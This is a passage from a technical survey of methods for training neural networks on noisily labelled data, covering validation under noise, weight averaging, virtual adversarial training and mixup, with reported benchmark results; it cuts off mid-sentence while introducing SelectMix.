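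The cause of the gain over ordinary training is also hard to identify. The loss tended to explode without the consistency term, so the ordinary networks trained at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for mean teacher. A high learning rate slows memorisation by itself, so it may account for part of the gain. All the accuracies also come from the epoch with the best validation result, so they do not show how many wrong labels a mean teacher would reproduce if training continued.

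### Choosing a network with noisy validation labels

SELF uses validation accuracy to select the network in each round and to decide when to stop. The validation labels can be noisy because their errors are independent of those in the training set, so memorising wrong training labels does not improve a network's validation accuracy.

Heavy noise, however, weakens this signal. On CIFAR-10 at ρ = 80%, a correct prediction matches the validation label 20% of the time and an incorrect one 8.9% of the time, so a network whose true accuracy is 10 points higher scores only about 1.1 points higher on the validation set. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation of that score due to chance is about 0.5 points, equivalent to almost 5 points of true accuracy. At ρ = 40%, the standard deviation is equivalent to about 1.3 points of true accuracy.

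A set of 1,000 clean images would also give an uncertainty of about 1.3 points. Validating on such a set raised accuracy at ρ = 80% from 69.91% to 79.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.09% to 46.43% on CIFAR-100. At ρ = 40% on CIFAR-10, the gain was only 1.4 points. *SELF* therefore attributes most of the decline at 80% to the noisy validation set. The calculation also assumes symmetric noise. If annotators make the same systematic mistakes in the training and validation sets, a network that learns those mistakes will score higher in validation.

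An averaged teacher can make the validation signal steadier. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025), a paper on satellite and aerial images, compared the student and teacher on noisy validation labels. The teacher's accuracy fluctuated less from epoch to epoch, so it was better suited to detecting when early learning ended.

### Averaging weights without a consistency term

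Mean teacher adds weight averaging and a consistency term to ordinary training. Averaging produces a network that predicts better, even if it never influences the student, while the consistency term changes what the student learns. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) studied averaging by itself in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*. They kept a running average of the weights during ordinary training and used it only for predictions.

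CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators, about 40% of them wrong in the versions used. With a 34-layer network, averaging the weights raised test accuracy from 78.09% to 86.71% on CIFAR-10N and from 55.47% to 65.15% on CIFAR-100N. Co-teaching, which trains two networks, had reached 83.83% and 60.30% on the same data.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also measured memorisation directly on CIFAR-100N. When the averaged network had fitted 90% of the right training labels, it reproduced 28.8% of the wrong ones. The network without averaging reproduced 68.2% when it reached the same 90%. Averaging therefore held back the fitting of wrong labels more than the fitting of right ones.

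In their explanation, a high learning rate makes each batch move the weights a long way, and this constant movement keeps the network from settling on a solution that fits individual wrong labels. The movement also makes the current weights inaccurate. Ordinary training reduces the inaccuracy by lowering the learning rate, which lets the network memorise wrong labels. Averaging the weights cancels much of the movement while the learning rate is still high.

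The protection disappeared when the learning rate fell. On CIFAR-100N, the averaged network peaked around epoch 100 of 200 and then declined to 55.5%, no better than ordinary training. By the end, both networks had memorised all the wrong labels. In a run on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Morales-Brotons and colleagues held the learning rate constant after the best epoch, and continued training did not cause this overfitting.

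The reported gains thus depend on stopping at the right time. Morales-Brotons and colleagues chose the epoch using a held-out fifth of the training images. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10N was 85%, close to the test accuracy and far above the share of correct labels, which implies they measured it against clean labels. Finding the best epoch would be harder with only noisy labels.

Their average also replaced its content much more slowly than a typical mean teacher does, taking about 14 epochs to replace half. Such long averages are difficult to use as teachers in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics gathered during training. These statistics become unreliable when averaged over long windows, and recomputing them takes an extra pass through the training data. Doing this once at the end adds little computation, but repeating it throughout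 training adds a lot.

In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how weight averaging combines with other common regularisers. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, in which a replacement label could be the same as the true one.

| Other regularisers | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
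|---|---|---|
| None | 31.76% | 40.02% |
| Stronger augmentation | 36.82% | 43.09% |
| Sharp drop in the learning rate | 41.15% | 44.14% |
| Both | 45.05% | 47.82% |

Averaging helped in every case, but it added only 3.0 points when combined with the sharp drop in the learning rate, compared with 8.3 points on its own. That schedule keeps the rate high until the training loss stops improving, then cuts it to 1% of its initial value. The smaller gain fits the explanation that averaging works largely by making a high learning rate usable. Kang and colleagues also found that at a constant rate of 0.1, the loss on wrong labels stayed high while the loss on right ones fell, whereas at 0.001 the network fitted the wrong labels sooner.

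The 8.3 points gained from averaging alone are more than the 6.4 that mean teacher gained over ordinary training on CIFAR-100 at ρ = 80%. The networks, training settings and definitions of noise differ, so the comparison does not show that the consistency term is useless. None of these experiments on wrong labels measures what the term adds to a network whose weights are already averaged. The closest evidence comes from Tarvainen and Valpola's experiments with few labels. When they used the average only for predictions, not as the student's target, the network learned more slowly and began to overfit earlier.

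## Virtual adversarial training: smoothing predictions in the most sensitive direction

Temporal ensembling and mean teacher compare predictions under random disturbances, such as small shifts and added noise. However, a network that barely responds to most small changes in a photograph's thousands of pixel values may still switch class after one particular small change. Virtual adversarial training searches for the small change that alters the prediction most and penalises the network for responding to it.

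Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Virtual Adversarial Training* for datasets with few labels and for fully labelled ones. They tested it only with correct labels, so the limited evidence on wrong labels comes from later work.

### Finding the worst perturbation

Let p(k) be the probability of class k for an input x, and q(k) the probability for the perturbed input x + r. Miyato and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

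D(r) = p(1) log[p(1)/q(1)] + … + p(K) log[p(K)/q(K)]

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. In the earlier Π-model example, where "cat" fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.35, it is 0.27. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the r of length at most ε that makes D(r) largest. Its length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input. With this r, the loss for a labelled example is

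−log p(y) + w · D(r)

An unlabelled example contributes only the second part. Miyato and colleagues set w to 1 in their benchmark tests and tuned only ε. For small ε, w and ε are interchangeable because the penalty depends on the product wε².

A gradient search for r cannot start from x itself. D(r) has its minimum at r = 0, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction. Near that point the curvature determines the divergence:

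D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The worst direction is the eigenvector of H whose eigenvalue, h, is largest, and a perturbation of length ε along it gives a divergence of about ½ε²h. Calculating H itself would take a lot of computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its H has 9.4 million entries.

Power iteration finds the eigenvector without computing H. It starts from a random direction d, multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length one. Each repetition turns d further towards the worst direction. The product Hd is nearly proportional to the gradient of D a tiny step away from x in direction d, and one backward pass through the network supplies that gradient. A training step with one iteration then runs as follows:

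1. Compute the prediction p for x and hold it fixed as the target.
2. Move x a tiny step in a random direction and compute the gradient of D with respect to that step.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε to obtain r.
4. Compute q at x + r, then update the weights to lower both the cross-entropy at x and the divergence of q from the fixed target.

One iteration was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 14.18% with one iteration and 14.25% with four. This is partly because H has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has, and a single one dominates when the network's prediction is split between two classes. Training needs three backward passes per step instead of one, so it takes up to three times as long.

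Because the target is fixed, training moves the prediction at x + r towards the prediction at x and not the other way round, which *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) calls important. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues also tried differentiating through the search for r, but the gradient was too volatile to be useful. Treating r as a constant worked better, and fixing the target improved the results again.

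### Why the method needs no label

Ordinary adversarial training uses the given label both to find the worst perturbation and as the target for the perturbed input. Virtual adversarial training replaces that label with the network's own current prediction, which is the "virtual" label in the method's name.

The substitution matters when a label is wrong. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", adversarial training pushes the predictions for all nearby inputs towards "dog" as well. For this reason, Damodaran, Fatras and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization (WAR) on label noise*, reject adversarial training for noisy data. Early in training, the network still predicts "cat" for many such images, so virtual adversarial training pushes the predictions for nearby inputs towards "cat".

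Virtual adversarial training also did slightly better than adversarial training when the labels were correct. On MNIST with all labels, the error rate was 0.64% with virtual adversarial training, 0.71% with adversarial training under the same kind of limit on perturbation length, 0.84% with random perturbations, and 1.11% with none of these methods.

### A logistic example

A model with two classes and no hidden layers shows what the penalty does. Let v be the model's weight vector (the letter w already stands for the weight of the penalty), and let the probability of the first class be

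p = 1 / [1 + exp(−v·x)]

A perturbation r changes the score v·x by v·r. Among perturbations of length ε, the change is largest when r points along v or directly against it, and its size is then ε‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The worst direction is therefore the weight vector itself. For small ε, the penalty comes to about

½ε²p(1 − p)‖v‖²

The 2015 paper gives this formula. The model can reduce the penalty by shortening v, which makes the probability change more gradually between the classes, or by moving p away from one half. If ε‖v‖ is 1, the penalty is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.045 at p = 0.9 and 0.005 at p = 0.99.

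In the same model, a random direction is much weaker because a random perturbation of length ε is nearly perpendicular to v when the input has many dimensions. With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, its average penalty is 1/784 of the worst-case one. A larger w can make up for the difference in size, but that was not enough in real networks. Miyato and colleagues used the best weight for random perturbations, w = 7, and averaged nine of them at each step, but still got worse results on MNIST than with the single worst direction.

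### When a wrong label becomes costly to fit

Two photographs of cats might lie less than ε apart, with one labelled "cat" and the other "dog". A network that fits both labels might give each image's label a probability of 90% and the other class 10%. From either image, the search can reach the other one, where the probabilities are reversed, so each image has a divergence of at least 1.76. With w = 1, fitting both labels therefore adds at least 3.5 to the total loss. Predicting "cat" at 90% for both removes this penalty and raises the cross-entropy of the mislabelled image by only 2.2. Predicting "dog" for both would give the same total loss, but each further neighbour labelled "cat" would increase it. The penalty thus pools the labels of nearby images, as flat predictions do in temporal ensembling.

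*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general result for classifiers that fit every training label. Suppose the inputs fall into small balls, each containing one true class, and the training set is large enough to put a wrong label in every ball. Then every input in these balls is within one ball's diameter of a point that the classifier gets wrong. Where the classifier still predicts the right class, its prediction must therefore change nearby, and the penalty measures this change.

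Both arguments hold only if ε is large enough to reach a neighbour, and different photographs are usually much further apart than ε in pixel values. As with the Π-model, any protection must then come from features that images share inside the network.

An experiment with ordinary adversarial training suggests that the barrier to memorising wrong labels is far from complete. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were randomised. It still fitted about 8,000 of the randomised labels, including some that were correct by chance. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit correctly labelled but unusual images, the kind that Feldman argues a network should memorise.

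### Why the penalty also preserves mistakes

The factor p(1 − p) in the logistic penalty is the same whether the confident prediction is right or wrong. Once the network predicts "dog" for the mislabelled cat with 99% probability, the penalty is small. To return to "cat", the prediction has to pass through p = 0.5, where the penalty is 25 times as large for the same v. The consistency term also trains the network to predict "dog" for the surrounding inputs.

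Virtual adversarial training also has no lag in its target, because the target is the network's current prediction. The targets in temporal ensembling and mean teacher lag behind the network because they draw on earlier predictions or weights.

Dong and colleagues observed a similar sequence with TRADES, an adversarial training method whose loss has nearly the same form. It adds a worst-case divergence, with a weight of 6, to the cross-entropy on unperturbed images, but it uses a ten-step search and limits the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, TRADES still reached nearly 100% training accuracy on both perturbed and unperturbed images. During the first 25 epochs, the cross-entropy dominated and the network began to memorise the labels, and only the accuracy on unperturbed images rose. Later the divergence term grew stronger and extended the memorised labels to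 nearby inputs.

Completely random labels leave no majority to recover, so we cannot predict from this result what happens when some labels are right. But it shows that a penalty of this kind cannot by itself stop a large network from memorising.

### Tests on text with wrong labels

Lee, Kim and Seo (2022) ran the most direct test in *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels*. They trained a single-layer convolutional network on four datasets: AG-News (news articles in four classes), TREC (questions in six), DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14) and SST-2 (film reviews labelled positive or negative). Words cannot change by small amounts, so the method perturbs the vectors that represent them.

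Each corrupted label was equally likely to be any of the wrong classes under uniform noise, while a randomly drawn distribution made some wrong classes more likely than others under class-dependent noise. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. Its last column shows a variant that perturbs the network's final features instead of the word vectors.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Virtual adversarial training | Perturbing final features |
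|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 50% uniform | 75.42% | 89.21% | 90.70% |
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 59.94% | 87.74% | 88.92% |
| AG-News, 50% class-dependent | 65.09% | 87.92% | 88.28% |
| AG-News, 60% class-dependent | 45.79% | 60.93% | 62.93% |
| TREC, 50% uniform | 61.53% | 77.51% | 85.48% |
| SST-2, 45% uniform | 58.10% | 69.76% | 68.41% |
| DBpedia, 90% uniform | 34.01% | 93.53% | 95.36% |
| DBpedia, 90% class-dependent | 12.42% | 10.27% | 10.12% |

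The gains are large as long as the true label remains the most common one in its class. On DBpedia with 90% uniform noise, 10% of the entries in a class have the right label and about 7% have each wrong one. Accuracy there stayed above 93%. With 90% class-dependent noise, even a slightly uneven distribution can make a wrong label more common than the right one, and the method did not help. The sharp fall on AG-News between 50% and 60% class-dependent noise probably has the same cause.

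Lee and colleagues used early stopping, and they chose when to stop with a development set that also had flipped labels. As with SELF, such a set gives a weak signal under heavy noise. At 90% uniform noise on DBpedia, a network whose true accuracy is 10 points higher scores only 0.3 points higher on such a set. When a wrong label is the most common one, the worse network may even score higher.

The ordinary network's accuracy is also surprisingly low for a network stopped at its best epoch. In the MNIST runs described earlier, ordinary training still peaked at 94.8% with 60% of the labels wrong. Some of the gap in the table may therefore reflect how well early stopping worked for each method. Lee and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels the networks reproduced. In their training curves at 50% uniform noise, the ordinary network's test accuracy peaks and then drops quickly, while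 the feature-level variant's keeps rising slightly. They show no such curves for the standard method.

The feature-level variant is close to the logistic example, because only the final softmax layer lies between the perturbed features and the prediction. Finding the most sensitive direction requires gradients from that layer alone, which made the variant about five times as fast as the standard method. In principle, training could reduce this penalty without changing any prediction, by enlarging the features and shrinking the last layer's weights in proportion. The variant was still more accurate in most settings, but not on SST-2 at 45%.

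In a search over values from 0 to 3, the best ε increased with the noise rate, so ε is as hard to choose in practice as temporal ensembling's w.

### Tests on images

Damodaran and colleagues tested a closely related method on images with asymmetric noise. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they relabelled, for example, sandals as sneakers and dresses as T-shirts. Only five of the ten classes received wrong labels, so the overall noise rate is lower than the percentages in the table. Each accuracy is an average over the last ten epochs of three runs, so it reflects any accuracy lost late in training.

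| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% noise | With the penalty, 20% noise | Ordinary training, 40% noise | With the penalty, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.02% | 93.10% | 78.85% | 89.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.26% | 88.91% | 76.23% | 81.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.81% | 65.44% | 42.45% | 55.75% |

With correct labels, the penalty changed accuracy by less than one point. Its ε was 0.005, far too small for a perturbation to reach another image, so the gains cannot come from directly connecting neighbours. The divergence is also taken in the opposite direction, from the perturbed prediction to the original one. Damodaran and colleagues show that this amounts to training on a blend of the given label and the perturbed prediction, plus a term that favours uncertainty. They used w = 5, which makes the given label only a sixth of the blend.

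Accuracy depends heavily on w. In single runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, it was 77.25% at w = 1, 81.37% at w = 5, 76.84% at w = 10 and 57.36% at w = 20. With Miyato and colleagues' original settings, the network overfitted the wrong labels late in training. The penalty treats every pair of classes alike, so making it too strong smooths away real differences between similar classes. Damodaran and colleagues' own method varies the strength according to how similar the class names are. It raised accuracy at 40% noise to 84.55%, but did worse than the uniform penalty on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise.

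They also classified the pixels of aerial photographs after mislabelling a third of the objects, such as cars and buildings. The penalty raised accuracy from 63.95% to 77.1%, compared with 83.89% for training on clean labels. Bootstrapping, which needs no search for a perturbation, reached 78.87%.

Robustness to small perturbations is not a reliable sign that a network resists wrong labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise and found some that withstood adversarial attacks but handled the wrong labels poorly, and others that did the reverse.

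### Tests on language models

There is even less evidence for pretrained language models. In *BOND*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained the 2019 language model RoBERTa to find names of people, places and organisations, using labels made by automatically matching text against a knowledge base. Adding virtual adversarial training raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.61% to 76.38% on news articles but lowered it from 51.55% to 47.54% on Wikipedia text. Liang and colleagues conclude that the method works well only with high-quality labels.

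In the news articles, matching found 64% of the names, and the method raised the model's recall by 2 points. In the Wikipedia text, matching found only 48%, so most names had the label "not a name", and recall fell by 9 points. These results fit the idea of pooling, but two datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

No one appears to have tested virtual adversarial training as a defence against wrong labels in current large language models. The October 2026 review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* lists the method only as a defence against variations in the input.

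## Mixup: training on blends of examples and labels

Mixup blends two training images, blends their labels in the same proportion and trains the network on the result. It changes the training data, whereas temporal ensembling, mean teacher and virtual adversarial training add a consistency term to the loss. When the blending is strong, a mislabelled image almost never appears on its own, which makes its label harder to fit.

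Zhang and colleagues introduced mixup in 2017 and tested it on wrong labels in the same paper. Unlike Laine and Aila, they measured how many of the wrong labels the network reproduced.

### How mixup makes a blend

Write each label y as a list of K probabilities, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For two training examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), mixup draws a proportion λ between 0 and 1 and trains on

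x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a photograph of a cat with one of a truck so that every pixel is 70% cat and 30% truck, and it blends their labels in the same proportions. The cross-entropy is then −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(truck), which is lowest when the network predicts 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. In practice, each training step draws one λ and blends the batch with a shuffled copy of itself. This takes one forward pass per image, compared with two for the Π-model and mean teacher, and stores nothing extra between steps.

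Ordinary training checks the network's predictions only at the training examples. Data augmentation adds points near them, such as shifted or mirrored images, on the assumption that the class stays the same. Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples, which may belong to different classes, and blends their labels to match. It does not require knowing which alterations preserve the class, so it also works on sound recordings and tables of measurements.

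Blending both images and labels lowers test error more than either change alone. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels and weak weight decay, Zhang and colleagues found a test error of 5.53% for ordinary training and 4.24% for mixup. Blending only the images and keeping the label of the larger part gave 5.17%. Smoothing the labels by a fixed amount gave 5.25% at best, and combining blended images with smoothed labels gave 4.98%. Blending only images of the same class gave 5.23%. With stronger weight decay, label smoothing reached 5.02%, but mixup still had a lower error of 4.68%.

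### How α sets the strength

Mixup draws the mixing proportion λ from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. The distribution is symmetric around one half, and its standard deviation is 1/(2√(2α + 1)). A small α puts most draws close to 0 or 1, α = 1 makes all proportions equally likely, and a large α concentrates them around one half. As α approaches zero, mixup turns into ordinary training.

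| α | Standard deviation of λ | Average share of the larger part | Blends that are more than 90% one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 75% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 60% | 0.007% |
| 32 | 0.06 | 55% | practically none |

With α = 32, about 95% of the blends contain between 38% and 62% of each image, so the network trains almost entirely on heavily mixed images, although it will have to classify unmixed ones.

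### The test with random labels

To test mixup on wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues randomised 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs. They compared mixup with dropout, which they considered the best existing method for corrupted labels. The table shows each method at the best setting they found. Both training errors come from the last epoch.

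| Labels randomised | Method | Best test error | Final test error | Training error, right labels | Training error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary training | 12.7% | 16.6% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| 20% | Dropout | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.26% | 83.55% |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 8 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 2.27% | 86.32% |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 4, with dropout | 6.2% | 6.2% | 1.92% | 85.02% |
| 50% | Ordinary training | 18.8% | 44.6% | 0.26% | 0.64% |
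| 50% | Dropout | 14.1% | 15.5% | 12.71% | 86.98% |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 32 | 11.3% | 12.7% | 5.84% | 85.71% |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 8, with dropout | 10.9% | 10.9% | 7.56% | 87.90% |
| 80% | Ordinary training | 36.5% | 73.9% | 0.62% | 0.83% |
| 80% | Dropout | 30.9% | 35.1% | 29.84% | 86.37% |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 32 | 25.3% | 30.9% | 18.92% | 85.44% |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 8, with dropout | 24.0% | 24.8% | 19.70% | 87.67% |

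Mixup prevented most of the rise in test error that occurred late in ordinary training. With 50% of the labels randomised, it reduced the final test error from 44.6% to 12.7%. With 80% randomised, it reduced the final error from 73.9% to 30.9%, but the error still rose by 5.6 percentage points after the best epoch. Adding dropout prevented most of that rise.

The last column is easy to misread because a network can match some random labels without memorising them. If the random labels come from all ten classes with equal probability, any prediction that ignores an image's own label will match that label 10% of the time. A network that always predicts the true class, or one that guesses, would therefore have an error of 90% on these labels. The networks trained with mixup alone had errors of about 86%, so they matched 14% of the random labels. Chance cannot explain the extra 4 points, because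 the standard deviation with 25,000 random labels is only 0.2 points. The excess corresponds to memorising about 5% of the random labels, compared with over 99% for ordinary training.

Ordinary training with 80% of labels replaced at random ended at 26.1% accuracy, which supports the assumption that a random label could equal the true one. Under that assumption, 28% of images would have the right label, compared with only 20% if the true class were excluded from the draw. If it was excluded, the mixup networks memorised about 13% of the wrong labels.

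Dropout limited memorisation of the random labels about as well as mixup did when 50% or 80% of the labels were random. But mixup fit the correct labels better. With 50% random labels, its training error on the correct ones was 5.84%, compared with 12.71% for dropout.

The values of α in this test are far above those that suit clean data. On ImageNet with its original labels, α between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy, and larger values led to underfitting. A network trained only on half-and-half averages could still fit the correct training labels on CIFAR-10, but its training error on the correct labels rose significantly on ImageNet. Even weak mixup can harm a small network. On a set of spoken commands, α = 0.2 cut the test error of an 11-layer network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of the much smaller LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3%.

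Zhang and colleagues conjecture that larger networks tolerate a larger α. They tested random labels only on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether an α large enough to prevent memorisation on ImageNet would still let a network learn the classes. The best α also rose with the noise rate, from 8 at 20% noise to 32 at 50% and 80%, so it is as hard to choose as temporal ensembling's w.

### Why blending makes a wrong label harder to fit

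Suppose a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog". When it is blended equally with a photograph of a truck, the target is half "dog" and half "truck", while blends of other cats with trucks have the target half "cat" and half "truck". To fit the wrong label, the network has to recognise this particular cat in the blend with the truck, and in later epochs in blends with other randomly chosen images. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be harder than learning what blends of correctly labelled images have in common.

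The 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and 200 epochs cover less than 1% of them, so a network cannot memorise the blends one by one. It could still match every blend perfectly if it fitted every label, including the wrong ones, on the original images and its predictions changed linearly between them. Mixup therefore makes memorising wrong labels harder but not impossible.

Blending also dilutes wrong labels with right ones. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) points out that even two mislabelled images can make a useful blend, because one may have the other's true class as its label. It also explains why mixup weakens under heavy noise, when most blends combine two wrong labels. If 20% of labels are redrawn from all ten classes, 67% of pairs have two right labels and only 3% have two wrong ones. If 80% are redrawn, 8% of pairs have two right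 labels and 52% have two wrong ones.

### What mixup penalises

Mixup's loss has no explicit penalty, but one can be derived mathematically. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Mixup Regularization* that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered data. The alteration moves every input and label towards the average of the training set, then adds random noise that is correlated between the input and its label.

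The distance moved depends on the average share of the larger part, given in the table for α. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the target for the labelled class falls from 1 to 0.775, and every other class gets 0.025. With α = 32, the values are 0.595 and 0.045. This amounts to label smoothing, which discourages the network from predicting any label with probability close to 1, including a wrong one.

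If the theory is right, a network trained with mixup should do better when test images are also moved towards the average and its outputs are rescaled to match. Carratino and colleagues found that this improved the accuracy of mixup-trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but made ordinarily trained networks worse.

The added noise penalises predictions that change steeply near the training examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derived a simple approximation. In the two-class model from the previous section, where the score is v·x, the main penalty for a training input x is

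½c · p(1 − p) · M(x), with c = α/(4α + 2)

Here M(x) is the average of [v·(r − x)]² over all training inputs r. The formula closely resembles the virtual adversarial penalty, ½ε²p(1 − p)‖v‖², but mixup measures the slope in the directions of the other training examples instead of the most sensitive direction. The full approximation also contains a term for the slope towards the average input. In a deep network, it has another term for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

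Mixup offers little protection against input changes in the worst direction because it doesn't search for that direction. On ImageNet, a one-step attack produced an error rate of 75.2% in a network trained with mixup and 90.7% in an ordinary one. A ten-step attack raised both error rates above 99%.

Mixup's penalty also fades as the network becomes confident, but this should be less of a problem for mixup because its softened labels keep the network from becoming too confident.

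The approximation does not fully explain the results with random labels. The factor c rises from 0.07 at α = 0.2 to 0.17 at α = 1 and 0.24 at α = 8, but only to 0.25 at α = 32. If the penalty were all that mattered, α = 8 and α = 32 would be almost equivalent. The derivation also assumes that each blend stays close to one of its two images, which is not true when α is large. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the approximation on a simple two-dimensional dataset. Carratino and colleagues checked a version of their own approximation on CIFAR-10, after dropping the curvature term because it made training unstable.

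Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup has no effect on a linear model with squared loss. The best fit is the same with and without blending, so a wrong label distorts it just as much. Any protection from mixup therefore depends on the kind of model and loss.

### When a blend looks like something else

Mixup assumes that the correct label for a blend of two inputs is the corresponding blend of their labels. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, showed that this can conflict with the labels of real examples. When they averaged a handwritten 1 with a handwritten 5, the result looked like an 8. Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", while real images that look nearly the same are labelled "8". They call this conflict manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs.

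In the proof, every valid input has exactly one class, so its correct target puts all the probability on that class. A blend of examples from two classes always has a target divided between them. If the blend is itself a valid input, it has two different targets, and no network can match both. This causes underfitting, because the network's predictions on real examples have to fall between the two targets. With a fifth of CIFAR-100 as training data, mixup with a badly chosen α did worse than ordinary training.

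Guo and colleagues proposed AdaMixUp, a variant in which an additional network learns which blending proportions are safe for each pair. It outperformed standard mixup on several image datasets. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) instead considers the distance between the two examples. However, when Zhang and colleagues blended each CIFAR-10 image only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours, the test error was 4.98%, compared with 4.24% for random pairs.

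*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which a classifier can nearly minimise the mixup loss and still misclassify original training examples. Failing to fit a training label helps if the label is wrong. But collisions between blended and original examples depend on where the inputs lie, not on whether their labels are right, so they can also stop a network from learning correct labels.

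### Long training fits noise that mixup creates

A blend with an unsuitable label is in effect a mislabelled example. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that a network eventually fits these labels too, even if every original label is correct.

In one experiment, an 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without data augmentation. With mixup, test error followed a U-shaped curve, as accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling. Ordinary training showed no such decline, and mixup outperformed it only for the first 400 epochs. The decline began earlier with smaller training sets and later with data augmentation. With augmentation and a tenth of the data, accuracy still rose and then fell, but the fall came much later in a run of 7,000 epochs.

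Liu and colleagues call a blend's label noisy if its most likely class differs from the class the blended image really belongs to. They proved a lower bound on how often this happens. Let f(x) be the true probability of some class at input x. The probability of a noisy label is at least

½ |f(x̃) − [λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)]|

The bound is zero for every class and every blend only if the true class probabilities change linearly between examples, which they rarely do. If the blend belongs to a third class, as with the 8 made from a 1 and a 5, the label is certain to be noisy.

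The training loss is little warning of the decline in test accuracy, because it keeps falling towards its minimum while accuracy gets worse. With α = 1, the lowest possible loss on a blend of two classes averages 0.5, because even a perfect prediction has to split its probability between them. With ten equally common classes, nine pairs in ten combine different classes, so the lowest possible average loss over all pairs is 0.45.

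Liu and colleagues analysed a simpler regression model with fixed features to explain the U shape. In this model, gradient descent first moves the weights towards the solution for clean labels, then gradually towards one that includes the noise, the same sequence as early learning followed by memorisation. In a small simulation, the decline started sooner when λ was always 0.5 than when it varied uniformly. A large α keeps λ close to 0.5, so the strong mixup that works best against wrong labels may also reach its turning point earlier.

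Their remedy is to switch mixup off partway through training and continue with unblended examples. When timed well, the switch prevented the decline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Switching too early gave no improvement, and switching too late left the network with noise it had already memorised. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) also finds that mixup helps mainly early in training and can be dropped later.

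Switching from mixup to ordinary training could backfire when the original labels are wrong. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gradient dropped to zero as soon as mixup stopped, because the network already fitted the original examples. If a network has not fitted the wrong labels, however, they will produce large gradients once mixup stops, and the network can start to memorise them.

### Memorisation that remains in the features

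A network that rarely outputs the wrong labels may still store information about individual images. Becker and colleagues tested for this on CIFAR-100 with their extra random labels, this time without the penalty. Training the added layer did not change the network's features, so the layer could predict the random labels only if the features already distinguished one image from another.

To test mixup, Becker and colleagues blended the random labels along with the images and classes, then measured accuracy on unblended images. Stronger mixup made the random labels harder to predict, but substantial memorisation remained even at α = 10.

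This finding is compatible with the low memorisation in the CIFAR-10 test, because features can identify a mislabelled cat even if the classifier does not use them to output "dog". All the class labels in the CIFAR-100 test were correct, so the test shows what the network could have memorised, not how many wrong labels it would have reproduced. Becker and colleagues compared the two measures on ImageNet with 10% label noise and found that the measures broadly agreed for dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, but they did not repeat the comparison for mixup.

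Measuring memorisation at a single layer can also be misleading. When Becker and colleagues penalised memorisation in the last layer of a 12-layer network, the random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6.

### Choosing what to blend

Mixup treats right and wrong labels alike, so later methods combine it with ways of telling them apart. DivideMix and ELR+, two systems built partly on averaged predictions, use mixup as one component. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SelectMix*, proposed a simpler combination that blends only the images whose labels look suspect:

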